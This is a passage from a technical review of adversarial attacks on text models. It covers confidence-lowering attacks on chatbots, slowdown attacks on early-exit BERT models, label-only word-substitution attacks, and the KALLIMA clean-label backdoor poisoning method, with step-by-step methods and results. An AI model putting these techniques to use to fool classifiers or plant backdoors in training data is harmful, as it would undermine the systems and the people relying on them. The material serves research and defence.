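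Standard detectors of adversarial images were less reliable against underconfidence attacks than against ordinary ones. A detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. On object images, the AUC of a detector called SpectralDefense was 100% for the ordinary version of the black-box attack and 70.5% for the underconfidence version. A second detector's AUC fell from 99.8% to 90.2%. The drop was smaller for gradient-based attacks on traffic signs, where both detectors still had AUCs of about 95%.

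Temperature scaling gave almost no protection against the maximum miscalibration attack. It reduced ResNet-50's calibration error on unaltered object images to 0.034, but the error rose to 0.643 under attack. Obadinma and colleagues designed a defence, compression scaling, that kept the error under attack to 0.218 by mapping low confidence scores to high ones. This relies on the model being right most of the time.

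For text, the closest evidence concerns the confidence that chatbots state when asked how sure they are, for example "B, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, looked for small changes to a prompt that lower this number. One of their methods is a version of TextFooler guided by the stated confidence instead of class probabilities. Another searches for a fixed string of words that lowers the stated confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question.

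The experiments used general, medical and legal questions and measured the models' stated confidence in several ways, including with step-by-step reasoning and by averaging over repeated answers. The main targets were Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with checks on two larger models. The attacks lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences tested failed or made matters worse. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

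These attacks let the answer change, so they are not calibration attacks in the strict sense. In the worst case, the model changed its answer on every question it had originally got right. Obadinma and Zhu point out that lower confidence doesn't have to change the answer. A large enough drop in probability flips a classifier's label, but a chatbot can say "B, 10%" and still answer B, so the frequent changes of answer are a finding about these models.

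### Slowing a model down

Early-exit language models save computation by classifying easy texts before running all their layers. The developer attaches a small classifier to each intermediate layer, and the model stops when one of these classifiers is confident enough in its prediction. BERT's base version has 12 layers, so the model might stop after the fourth for an easy review and run all 12 for a difficult one. An attacker who keeps the confidence of the early predictions low can force the model to run every layer, which raises the operator's costs and delays the response.

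Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, built such an attack, called WAFFLE. It scores an edited text by how close the prediction at every early exit is to an even split between the classes. With two classes, an exit that gives one of them a probability of p contributes

1 − |2p − 1|

to the score, before averaging over the exits. This is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.8 when p is 0.6 and 0.1 when p is 0.95. It is also 0.1 when p is 0.05, so an edit that makes an exit confidently wrong is worth no more than one that leaves it confidently right.

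The main version of WAFFLE is TextFooler with this score guiding the search, and it stops once the score reaches a set level. Unlike TextFooler, it returns its edited text even if the score never reaches that level, since any delay is useful to the attacker.

Coalson and colleagues tested three early-exit designs. DeeBERT stops when an exit's prediction is certain enough, PABEE stops when enough exits in a row agree, and PastFuture also estimates what later exits would predict. The researchers measured efficacy, which is close to 1 when most texts leave at an early exit and close to 0 when hardly any do. The table compares WAFFLE with ordinary TextFooler on four combinations of design and task.

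| Model and task | Accuracy: original | TextFooler | WAFFLE | Efficacy: original | TextFooler | WAFFLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeeBERT, duplicate questions | 92% | 67% | 69% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| DeeBERT, matching questions to answers | 88% | 78% | 62% | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| PABEE, film reviews | 93% | 22% | 50% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| PastFuture, whether one sentence follows from another | 86% | 42% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

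On duplicate-question detection, TextFooler made DeeBERT slightly faster while reducing its accuracy by 25 points. Coalson and colleagues suggest that ordinary attacks make the model more confident in the wrong answer, so it exits early with that answer. But TextFooler roughly halved PastFuture's efficacy in the example above, so their description of such attacks as ineffective at causing slowdown is too strong for PastFuture.

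WAFFLE also reduced accuracy a great deal, although its score never rewards a wrong label. Predictions close to an even split can easily change to the wrong label, and the search doesn't require the label to stay correct. In one example from a grammar task, changing "He" to "Her" made the model run past all 11 early exits and then give the wrong label.

In 100 texts edited to slow PastFuture, Coalson and colleagues found no relation between the share of words changed and the number of extra layers the model used. They then checked 100 texts that WAFFLE had edited to slow DeeBERT. In 84, the subject and verb no longer agreed, and in 31, a name had changed. But TextFooler's edits often had the same faults and caused little delay, so bad grammar can't fully explain the slowdown.

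An attacker without access to the victim model could prepare the texts on a surrogate, but the surrogate has to be similar. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, texts prepared on one BERT model with PastFuture exits halved the efficacy of another, from 0.50 to 0.25. Texts prepared on a BERT model with PABEE exits barely slowed a PABEE model built on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, whose efficacy fell from 0.22 to 0.21. On film reviews, adding the single word "unable" to the start of every text lowered efficacy by 9% and accuracy by 14%.

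Adversarial training didn't solve the problem. With PABEE's usual settings, the retrained models had an efficacy of about 0.04 before any attack, so they saved almost no computation even on unedited texts. Asking ChatGPT to correct the edited texts worked better. On 50 examples of the sentence-pair task, the average exit moved from layer 11.5 back to layer 7.5, and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. Grammarly, a grammar checker, made almost no difference. However, passing every input through a large chatbot would presumably use far more computation than a small model's early exits could save.

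## What can an attacker aim for when the model returns only a label?

If a service returns only a label, an attacker can't tell how far an edit has lowered the probability of the correct label. Even when the label changes, the drop may be small, such as from 0.55 to 0.45. Attackers therefore aim to flip the label, which they can confirm with a single query. To keep the number of edits small, they first find any edited text that the model gets wrong, then undo as many edits as they can while the label stays wrong.

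### Working back from a heavily edited text

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, set out the method that most later attacks follow. They look for the edited text X′ that maximizes

Sim(X, X′) subject to F(X′) ≠ F(X).

The model only has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the attacker can compute the similarity without querying it. The search has three steps:

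1. The attacker replaces randomly chosen words with random near-synonyms until the label changes. If it is still correct after 30% of the words have changed, the attack fails.
2. The attacker checks, for each replaced word, whether the label would stay wrong if the original word came back. The words that pass go on a list, with those that would make the text most similar to the original at the top. The attacker restores them in that order and stops just before the correct label returns.
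3. A genetic algorithm improves the result. It keeps a population of misclassified versions, mixes pairs of them word by word, and tries the original word or a better synonym at each changed position. A new version survives only if its label is wrong and it is at least as similar to the original.

Suppose the first step turns "a touching and clever film" into "a poignant and crafty footage", which the model labels negative. Restoring only "film" or only "touching" leaves the label negative, but restoring only "clever" makes it positive. The attacker restores "film" first. If also restoring "touching" would make the label positive, the second step ends with two changed words instead of three.

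In attacks on BERT using full IMDB film reviews, random replacement alone changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0% and raised similarity from 0.60 to 0.80. The genetic algorithm then reduced the share of changed words to 3.1% and raised similarity to 0.89. Without the restoration step, the genetic algorithm reached 4.2%, since it also tries the original words, but it ran at least five times slower on average.

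An attacker learns more from the labels by starting from a bad edit that is already misclassified. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker* that swapping a word in an unedited text rarely changes the label, so the attacker learns little about which words matter. Swapping a word in an already misclassified text often brings the correct label back.

TextHacker keeps a table of weights for word positions and updates it after each swap. A position loses weight if the label stays wrong, which makes its original word more likely to be restored, and gains weight if the correct label returns. On IMDB reviews, removing the table raised the share of changed words from 3.4% to 6.2% and lowered the success rate slightly, from 81.5% to 79.6%.

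### Fewer queries for the same edits

A genetic algorithm has to query the model about many versions of each text. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, 2022) uses a single edited text instead of a population. It represents the edits as a matrix of shifts in word-vector space and adjusts the matrix by estimating gradients. Its objective rewards similarity of the whole text to the original, keeps each new word close to the one it replaces, and penalizes the number of changed words.

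Liu and colleagues argue that such gradient estimates are unreliable and waste queries. Their HQA-Attack also changes how the original words are restored. Maheshwary and colleagues rank the replaced words once, but each restoration can change the best order for the rest. HQA-Attack ranks them again after every restoration and stops only when restoring any remaining word would make the label correct again. For n changed words, this takes up to n(n + 1)/2 queries. A review with 67 changed words could need about 2,300, so the attack first removes unnecessary replacements in a pass that needs fewer queries.

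HQA-Attack then looks for better synonyms without trying them all. For each changed word, it tests five random synonyms and keeps the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong. It then computes, without querying the model, which of five neighbours of that synonym would raise the similarity. It uses those comparisons to find a direction in the space of word vectors, then picks a synonym of the original word that lies in that direction and keeps the label wrong.

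Liu and colleagues compared the three attacks on BERT with a limit of 1,000 queries per text. Each cell gives the share of words changed, with the similarity to the original in brackets.

| Attack | Film-review sentences | News topics | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheshwary and colleagues | 14.5% (0.625) | 17.8% (0.605) | 5.6% (0.832) |
| TextHoaxer (Ye) | 11.9% (0.673) | 15.8% (0.632) | 5.2% (0.847) |
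| HQA-Attack (Liu and colleagues) | 11.1% (0.742) | 11.0% (0.738) | 3.6% (0.892) |

HQA-Attack changes fewer words than TextHoaxer, but the difference is less than a fifth of a word per sentence on film reviews, where sentences average 20 words. Most of its gain there is in similarity to the original text, so it mainly finds better replacements. On news items of about 43 words, it changes about two fewer words.

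Restoration again accounts for most of the reduction in edits. Against WordCNN, a small convolutional network, random replacement changed 31.0% of the words in full film reviews. The complete HQA-Attack changed 3.3%, compared with 17.2% without its restoration step and 3.9% without its synonym search.

### Starting from the original text

Liang and colleagues object that an attacker who begins with a heavily edited text spends too many queries on the way back. PivotAttack begins with the unedited text and looks for a small set of words that anchors the prediction. For a candidate set S, the attacker keeps the words in S, disturbs the others at random and records how often the label survives:

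p_S = share of disturbed copies, with S intact, that keep the original label.

Liang and colleagues call this share the retention precision. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" has the highest retention precision of any single word, but it falls short of the threshold. "Great" and "character" together pass the threshold and become the pivot set. The attacker then replaces both words with near-synonyms, hoping the prediction fails without them.

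Retention precision is the closest thing to a score in these label-only attacks, since it averages many yes-or-no answers into a number between 0 and 1. But an attacker can't use it to verify a probability drop, because it measures how often the label stays the same when the rest of the text is randomly altered, and there is no fixed way to convert that into a class probability.

It also uses up queries quickly. In the main experiments, the attacker had 100 queries per text and could use up to 80 of them to find the pivot set. The first estimate for each candidate rests on five copies, so it can take only six values. PivotAttack uses a bandit algorithm to give further queries to the most promising candidates. The algorithm has a statistical guarantee, but it is very weak with the published settings. It ensures only that the chosen set's retention precision, which ranges from 0 to 1, is within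 0.9 of the best with a probability of at least 15%.

The pivot set helps modestly. Against WordLSTM, a small recurrent network, choosing the set at random lowered the success rate from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews and from 50.6% to 46% on film-review sentences.

Against BERT, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of film-review sentences, changing 5.9% of the words. It succeeded on only 9.7% of Yelp reviews, but it changed just 1.0% of the words, or one to two per review, and the edited texts had a similarity of 0.995 to the originals. The attack was also tested on two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. One prominent result, a 93.5% success rate on Yahoo topics, comes from a version of Qwen2.5 that had classified only 23.7% of the texts correctly before the attack.

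Edit rates and success rates need to be read together. With 100 queries against BERT on film-review sentences, TextHoaxer succeeded on 37.0% of texts and changed 4.9% of the words in Liang and colleagues' tests, but succeeded on 93.6% and changed 16.9% in Guo and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different copies of BERT, but the main reason for the difference is probably that Liang and colleagues limited how many words an attack could change. A strict limit excludes texts that need many edits, which lowers both the success rate and the average edit rate.

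### Spending a small query budget

LBA, the attack of Guo and colleagues, returns to the heavily edited starting point but doesn't settle one word before moving to the next. It repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random, proposes another synonym there and decides whether the proposal deserves a query. The decision combines how often changes at that position have produced a wrong label so far with a quality score for the proposed text:

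Q = 0.25 · similarity + 0.50 · reduction in changed words + 0.15 · grammar + 0.10 · perplexity term.

The largest weight therefore goes to reducing the number of changed words. The last term should favour fluent text, but the published formula normally gives higher scores to text with higher perplexity, which is less fluent. This may be a misprint.

With very few queries, LBA changes far fewer words than the other label-only attacks. On BERT with 50 queries per film-review sentence, it changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for TextHoaxer and 25.2% for HQA-Attack. The gap narrows with more queries. At 150 queries, LBA changed 12.1% and HQA-Attack 14.4%.

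LBA's lead on long texts may depend partly on which model is attacked. With 1,000 queries against BERT on IMDB reviews, HQA-Attack changed 10.1% of the words in Guo and colleagues' tests but 3.6% in Liu and colleagues' own, about the same as LBA's 3.7%. On WordCNN and WordLSTM, Guo and colleagues obtained lower figures for HQA-Attack than Liu and colleagues did, so they don't seem to have run it badly in general. The gap on BERT may come from differences between the two copies of the model or the samples of reviews.

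Guo and colleagues also attacked three chatbot models, all now old. Against one from OpenAI's GPT-4o family, LBA succeeded on 71.7% of film-review sentences with 50 queries and on 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200. In the Yelp reviews, similarity fell to 0.77 and LBA changed 22.3% of the words. Any careful reader would notice that many changes, which amount to roughly 34 words in a review of average length.

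### Do scores save edits?

Maheshwary and colleagues report that their label-only attack made smaller edits than TextFooler, which has more information because it uses the model's probabilities. Against BERT on film-review sentences, the label-only attack changed 10.7% of the words and TextFooler changed 16.7%. However, they don't report how many queries their attack used, and it changes more words when queries are limited. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it changed 14.5% of the words with 1,000 queries.

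Yu and colleagues limited every attack to 2,000 queries and counted a success only if fewer than 25% of the words had changed. On full film reviews with BERT, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of texts, while PSO, an attack that uses probabilities to guide a population of candidates, succeeded on 60.3%. The two attacks changed similar shares of the words (3.4% and 3.7%). On film-review sentences, PSO succeeded slightly more often than TextHacker (74.4% against 73.1%). It also did better on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, where the limit was 500 queries. PSO needs many queries to improve its population, which probably explains its weakness on long texts.

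TextFooler is a better test because it needs fewer queries. Guo and colleagues ran it under the same budgets as LBA, but against BERT it succeeded on far fewer texts than LBA did, so its edit rates come from an easier set of texts. Against WordCNN, with the largest budgets, the two success rates were close enough for the edit rates to be compared.

| Texts and query limit | Success: TextFooler | Success: LBA | Words changed: TextFooler | Words changed: LBA | Similarity: TextFooler | Similarity: LBA |
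|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, 150 | 96.1% | 98.1% | 13.6% | 11.3% | 0.869 | 0.888 |
| News topics, 300 | 89.2% | 88.3% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 0.881 | 0.897 |
| Yelp reviews, 600 | 95.7% | 99.4% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 0.956 | 0.951 |
| Full film reviews, 1,000 | 95.3% | 100% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.986 | 0.989 |

LBA changed fewer words on all four kinds of text. At each kind's average length, the difference is between about half a word and just over one word per text.

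TextFooler stops at the first flip, even if it has queries left, whereas LBA uses its remaining queries to reduce the number of edits, so this result doesn't mean that labels guide a search better than probabilities do. An attacker who sees the scores could also restore words after the flip, but Guo and colleagues didn't test that combination. Their results show that an attacker can reduce the number of edits without giving up the flip goal.

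### Measuring the drop on another model

An attacker who wants a probability drop but can't see the victim model's probabilities can measure the drop on a surrogate model. The attacker edits a text until the surrogate's probability for the original class has fallen by more than λ, then gives the edited text to the victim.

Maheshwary and colleagues object that training a surrogate model is expensive and requires information about the victim's training data, and that the method relies on edits transferring between models of different designs. Aiming for a probability drop also assumes that both models' confidence scores are on a similar scale. The attacker can check whether a label flip transferred with one query to the victim, but can't check a drop this way because the victim's label may stay the same whether or not the drop transferred.

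Maheshwary and colleagues also tested how well their attack transfers. They edited IMDB reviews to fool one model, then gave the edited reviews to two others. The table shows each model's accuracy.

| Reviews edited to fool | BERT | WordCNN | WordLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model (original reviews) | 90.0% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| BERT | 1.1% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| WordCNN | 84.6% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| WordLSTM | 80.8% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

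The edits almost always fooled the model they were made for but rarely fooled another model. The method is a likely cause, because it restores words until the text is only just on the wrong side of one model's decision boundary. A model with a slightly different boundary can still classify the text correctly.

Transfer was much stronger on SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs, where the attack changed 16.7% of the words, compared with 3.1% on the other dataset. Pairs edited to fool BERT reduced the accuracy of two other models from 86.0% to 53.0% and from 84.0% to 38.5%. This suggests that minimizing edits on a surrogate may reduce transfer, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

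These figures count labels, so they don't measure how far the probabilities moved. Probability drops may transfer more often than the table suggests, but testing this requires access to both models' scores.

Some attackers use a surrogate only to decide where to edit. VIWHard uses a local surrogate to find vulnerable words, then queries the victim for labels. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, with 100 queries against BERT, VIWHard succeeded on 39.0% of Yahoo texts and PivotAttack on 39.7%, and both changed about 2% of the words. On film-review sentences, VIWHard succeeded on 36.3% and PivotAttack on 47.5%.

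VIWHard keeps a label flip as the goal, so the attacker can still confirm each success from the victim model's label. A probability drop measured on a surrogate model makes more sense as a goal when the attacker doesn't need the victim's label for the edited text, as in clean-label poisoning, where Chen and colleagues measure the drop on several surrogates.

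## How does an attack that stops at a probability drop work?

KALLIMA, the method of Chen and colleagues, rewords training texts until surrogate models give the correct label a lower probability, then adds a trigger. The attacker puts these texts into the victim's training data rather than trying to get them past a finished classifier. The reworded texts should be hard to learn from, so that the trained model comes to rely on the trigger.

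### Why correct labels teach little about a trigger

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds texts to a classifier's training data that share a trigger and a label, called the target class. If the attack works, the trained model puts any text containing the trigger in the target class and classifies other texts normally. The simplest version adds the trigger to texts from other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who checks the data can spot the wrong labels, such as a scathing film review labelled positive. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker uses only texts that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone.

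The trigger is harder to teach when the content of a poisoned text already fits its label, as Kirci and Gursoy explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025). A model that can tell from "touching and clever" that a review is positive doesn't need to learn the trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper on images, describes the trigger as competing with the ordinary content of the class. According to *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023), such an attack can need up to ten times as many poisoned texts as one that changes labels.

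Under cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, each text pushes up the raw score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that class. A text at 0.70 therefore has thirty times the effect of a text at 0.99, since 1 − p is 0.30 rather than 0.01. The trigger gains weight only from the texts that contain it, so it gains little from those whose correct class already has a high probability.

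Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, demonstrated the problem on a set of small photographs with ten classes. When they added a trigger to a quarter of one class's images and changed nothing else, the backdoor worked on more than half of the test images for only one of the ten classes. They then altered the images before adding the trigger, making them as hard as possible for a separately trained model to classify, within a fixed limit on how much each image could change. With 75 altered images out of 5,000, the backdoor worked on more than half of the test images for five of the ten classes.

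The victim model classified the poisoned images correctly, but its loss on the same images without the trigger stayed high throughout training. It was evidently relying on the trigger instead of the picture.

A little random noise strengthened the attack, but a lot ruined it, so making the images hard to recognize was not enough by itself. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that when nothing recognizable is left, the model can fit the label with only a weak link to the trigger, too weak to override the content of a normal image. A poisoned example should therefore still contain clear content that points partly towards another class.

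An attacker can also look for hard examples instead of creating them. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) does this with images. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) does it with text by picking the paraphrases that a surrogate model trained on clean data is most likely to get wrong.

### How KALLIMA chooses its edits

Chen and colleagues brought the idea of altering the examples to text classification with KALLIMA, an attack they presented at ESORICS 2022, a security conference. KALLIMA looks for the smallest edit that lowers the probability by a set amount, whereas the image attack makes the example as hard to classify as it can with an alteration of a fixed size.

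The attacker trains k surrogates and then edits texts from their training data. Models tend to give the correct label a very high probability on texts they were trained on, so for most of these texts that probability probably starts high enough that lowering it by λ is easier than flipping the label.

The attacker ranks the words as TextFooler does, except that it masks each word instead of deleting it and averages the fall in the target class's probability over the surrogates:

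I(w) = (1/k) · Σ [f_j(x) − f_j(x with w masked)],

where f_j(x) is the probability that surrogate j gives the target class for the text x.

Next, the attacker collects substitutes from BERT, which was pretrained to guess masked words, and discards any word to which BERT gives a probability below 0.05, so at most 20 words can pass. A word with a high probability fits the gap but may change the meaning. For example, "good" and "bad" both fit "a ___ film". The attacker therefore also compares BERT's vectors for the old and new words and discards substitutes with a cosine similarity below 0.70.

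Finally, the attacker tries the substitutes on the surrogates in a greedy search like TextFooler's, but stops once the total drop in probability exceeds λ. The attacker also stops after about half the words in the text, even if the drop hasn't reached λ.

The formal statement of the goal requires the drop on every surrogate, but the pseudocode doesn't specify how to combine them. The pseudocode also departs from the stated aim of making the smallest possible edit:

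- It accepts the first substitute that reaches the goal, while TextFooler would compare all the successful ones and take the one that best preserves the meaning.
- It can make a swap that undoes earlier progress. Suppose that the first swap has lowered the probability by 0.15, and that the best substitute for the next word would leave a total fall of only 0.10. TextFooler would leave that word alone. KALLIMA makes the swap, because for each new word it compares the total fall with zero instead of with 0.15.
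- It returns the edited text even if the search gives up before reaching λ. Some poisoned texts may therefore fall short of the goal, and Chen and colleagues don't report how many.

A text that the surrogate already misclassifies comes back unedited, since it is hard enough as it is.

### A worked example

Chen and colleagues illustrate the search on a news item whose target class is World: "researchers have identified more genetic mutations that appear to be linked with cot death". The surrogate gives World a probability of 0.9946, and λ is 0.2. Masking "cot" lowers the probability by 0.0336, "mutations" by 0.0149 and "identified" by 0.0133, so the search starts with "cot".

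The substitutes for "cot" include "bed", "sleep" and "infant". None lowers the probability by more than 0.2, so the search keeps "sleep", which lowers it most, to 0.9117. Replacing "mutations" with "mutants" then lowers it to 0.6966. The total fall is now 0.298, so the search stops with two of 14 words changed.

| Text | Probability of World | Log-odds | Share of the distance to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
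| Original | 0.9946 | 5.22 | 0% |
| "cot" becomes "sleep" | 0.9117 | 2.33 | 55% |
| "mutations" becomes "mutants" | 0.6966 | 0.83 | 84% |

The second swap lowers the probability more than twice as much as the first, but the first lowers the log-odds nearly twice as much as the second (2.88 versus 1.50). The ranking also makes more sense in log-odds, because masking the two words lowers the log-odds by 2.01 and 1.34, which is in the same order as the swaps and not far from their effects.

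The classifier still labels the edited item World. The drop in probability covers 84% of the distance to the earliest point at which the label could flip with four topics. Any λ between 0.083 and 0.298 would have produced the same two swaps, so the exact threshold hardly matters for this text.

The log-odds can also be used to estimate roughly how much the trigger has to contribute. Suppose that in a two-class model, a text's log-odds are the sum of contributions from its content and the trigger, and that training continues until the poisoned text reaches a probability of 0.999, or log-odds of 6.91. The trigger then needs to add only 1.69 for the original text, whose content contributes 5.22, but 6.08 for the edited text, whose content contributes 0.83.

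If the attacker then adds the trigger to a text whose content favors the other class just as strongly, at −5.22, a contribution of 1.69 raises it to about −3.5 and the label stays the same. A contribution of 6.08 raises it to 0.86 and changes the label. If the search had continued until the edited text was exactly at the boundary, the trigger would have had to contribute 6.91, which is 14% more, so in this simple model stopping early weakens the trigger only slightly.

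Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation using probabilities. In their account, the probability of the target class rises with the product of two factors, one for the content and one for the trigger. If training brings this probability close to 100% for both versions of a text and the edited content contributes less, the trigger must contribute more. They concede that the gap between the two versions may narrow as training continues, since the model can also learn the edited wording.

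They checked this explanation on only one sentence, the item about cot death. The trigger contributed far more to the prediction than any other word in the model trained on edited texts, but it contributed little in the model trained on unedited texts. The loss curves of Tsipras and colleagues are better evidence for the mechanism, but they come from experiments on images.

### How well the backdoor works

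Chen and colleagues tested KALLIMA with four kinds of trigger: a changed character, an inserted rare word, an inserted fixed sentence, and back-translation. Back-translation means translating a text into another language and back, which tends to make it more formal. They used the datasets SST-2 (positive and negative film-review sentences), OLID (offensive and inoffensive posts) and AG News (four topics). They poisoned 10% of the target class in SST-2 (about 350 texts) and AG News (about 3,000), and 5% in OLID.

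The table gives the backdoor success rate for correctly labelled texts with and without KALLIMA's edits, and for unedited texts with wrong labels.

| Dataset and trigger | Correct labels, no edits | Correct labels, KALLIMA's edits | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, character | 54.41% | 82.64% | 87.72% |
| SST-2, rare word | 56.21% | 98.79% | 100% |
| SST-2, sentence | 95.33% | 100% | 100% |
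| SST-2, back-translation | 66.72% | 80.02% | 81.03% |
| OLID, character | 81.81% | 90.36% | 91.32% |
| OLID, rare word | 87.41% | 99.77% | 100% |
| OLID, sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLID, back-translation | 88.11% | 93.24% | 92.06% |
| AG News, character | 40.94% | 63.27% | 69.32% |
| AG News, rare word | 91.72% | 99.87% | 100% |
| AG News, sentence | 99.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AG News, back-translation | 32.83% | 71.58% | 78.60% |

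The edits raised the success rate in every case where it could still rise, and most of the results came close to those with wrong labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy with unedited poison. The inserted sentence worked almost as well without the edits. It is a long, fixed pattern, which a model can presumably learn even from easy texts.

The rates without edits may be inflated. Tsipras and colleagues leave out test images that already belong to the target class, since a correct prediction there would count as a success for the backdoor. Chen and colleagues don't mention doing the same with texts. If they kept them, a trigger with no effect would score about 50% on SST-2 and 25% on AG News. The lowest rates without edits, 54.41% and 32.83%, would then mean the backdoor had hardly worked, and the gains from editing would be larger than they look.

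Another of their experiments makes the headline gain look less secure. For the rare word on SST-2, the edits raised the success rate by 42.58 points when the word was inserted at a random position. When the word was always at the start, the success rate without edits was already 76.65%, and the edits added 23.13 points. At the end of the text, the edits added 9.51 points for the rare word and less than one point for the character trigger.

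Two sets of results for the character trigger also differ without explanation, though they appear to cover the same setting, with the change in the first word. Both give 82.64% with edits, but one gives 54.41% without edits and the other 62.41%. The paper reports no spread over repeated training runs, so it's unclear whether the difference is a misprint or ordinary variation.

Inserting the trigger before editing the text lowered the success rate on SST-2 by 4.86 points on average, because the edits sometimes overwrote the trigger. The edits removed 17.57% of the rare words and 13.23% of the character changes. Inserting the trigger last avoids this, but the trigger then changes the text after the attacker has measured its probability. After back-translation, only 81% of the edited texts still met the drop goal.

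### The size of the drop and its transfer to other models

On SST-2, Chen and colleagues varied λ and found that larger drops made the backdoor more effective. They conclude that a λ of at least 0.3 gives a high success rate with relatively few poisoned texts. But larger drops also made the texts less fluent. The best λ may differ between datasets, and Chen and colleagues don't state which one they used for the main results.

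In a two-class model, a λ of 0.3 requires most of the change in log-odds needed for a flip, and the search can also lower the probability more than required. To explain the idea behind KALLIMA, Chen and colleagues use the edited sentence "Campanona gets the hue just correct", which they say the model misclassifies as negative. Their example is therefore a full label flip, although the attack only required a probability drop.

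The attacker measures the drop on surrogate models, so the edits must also make the text hard for the victim model. To test this, Chen and colleagues used BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT (a compressed version of BERT) as victims. For each victim, they prepared the poison using either one of the three designs or all three as surrogates. Using all three worked better than using any one alone.

That comparison favours the combined surrogates, because they always include the victim's own design. Only the single-surrogate results show what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong design. All the results are backdoor success rates, which don't measure whether a drop of 0.2 on the surrogate was still about 0.2 on the victim. This matters less for poisoning than for an attack on a finished model, because the attacker needs the texts to be harder than average for the victim, and a drop that only partly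 transfers can still achieve that.

### What happens to the text

Chen and colleagues relaxed the goal to obtain "more natural and fluent sentences with the least modifications". They checked the result with automatic measures and compared poisoned text with and without the edits to cancel out the trigger's own effect.

Perplexity, measured with the language model GPT-2, rose by 12.74 on average. This seems small because film-review fragments can have very high perplexity. In You and Lowd's tests on SST-2, inserting a fixed sentence lowered average perplexity by 123, but the resulting texts were usually ungrammatical and human judges missed only 22% of them. A small rise in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that readers won't notice the edits.

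The similarity of the sentence vectors fell by less than 0.03, and the Jaccard similarity fell by less than 0.1. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. Chen and colleagues define the measure as a comparison of the whole poisoned set with the clean set. Pooling the vocabulary of many texts would hide most swaps, because a word that disappears from one text usually survives in another. If the figure were instead an average over pairs of texts, such a small drop would suggest that few words had changed. Replacing about one word in 19 lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.9 for a text with no repeated words, and the two swaps in the item about cot death lower it to 0.75.

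The printed samples show the edits more directly. All four come from SST-2 and are labeled "positive". The table leaves out the triggers and the changes they caused.

| Original wording | Edited wording | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| "bringing the story of spider-man to the big screen" | "making the legend of spider-man to the big screen" | 2 of 19 |
| "Campanella gets the tone just right", "in the middle of" (twice) | "Campanona gets the hue just correct", "in the halfway of" (twice) | 5 of 17 |
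| "memory lane for teens and young adults" | "remembering lane for childish and young adults" | 2 of 23 |
| "a little alien as a friend" | "a little alien as a roommate" | 1 of 9 |

Only the last of these reads naturally. "Making the legend of spider-man to the big screen" and "in the halfway of" are ungrammatical. "Childish" is an adjective where the sentence needs a noun, although one purpose of the cosine filter was to remove words with the wrong part of speech. "Childish" is also mildly insulting, so if that swap lowered the surrogate's probability that the review was positive, the drop may have been partly justified.

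Changing "Campanella" to "Campanona" doesn't change the sentiment, but it replaces a person's name with one that doesn't exist. This probably happened because BERT splits rare names into pieces and the search replaced the last piece. It is also surprising that "remembering" passed the 0.05 filter, because BERT should give nearly all the probability in "down ___ lane" to "memory".

The altered news item about cot death is no better. Cot death is the sudden, unexplained death of a baby, and "sleep death" is not an established name for it. "Genetic mutants" are organisms, while the mutations in the original are changes to genes. A reader might still assign the item to the same topic, but its finding has changed.

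The label can survive all of this. Chen and colleagues tested this with human readers, using texts from SST-2. For each trigger, they took 20 edited texts, the same 20 without the edits, and 20 texts with wrong labels. Five people labelled the sentiment of all 60 without being told which was which. Their labels matched the given ones about as often for the edited texts as for the unedited ones, and far less often for the wrongly labelled texts. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the mismatches came from the triggers.

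With only 20 texts in each group, one text shifts the result by five percentage points, so the study could easily miss a moderate difference. It also can't show that readers would overlook the edits, because they were asked only about sentiment. A person can label "in the halfway of sad" as positive and still notice that the wording is strange.

You and Lowd's study is useful for comparison, although it didn't include KALLIMA. Seven people labelled 20 texts from each attack. They agreed with the given label for 92.9% of the clean texts, so even perfectly poisoned texts shouldn't be expected to reach 100%. They agreed for 69.2% of the texts with an inserted fixed sentence. The trigger may not be the only reason for the lower agreement, because the study used poisoned texts that a surrogate was likely to misclassify, and people may find some of those hard too. In a separate task, the same people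 picked out texts that looked suspicious, which is closer to what someone cleaning a dataset would do.

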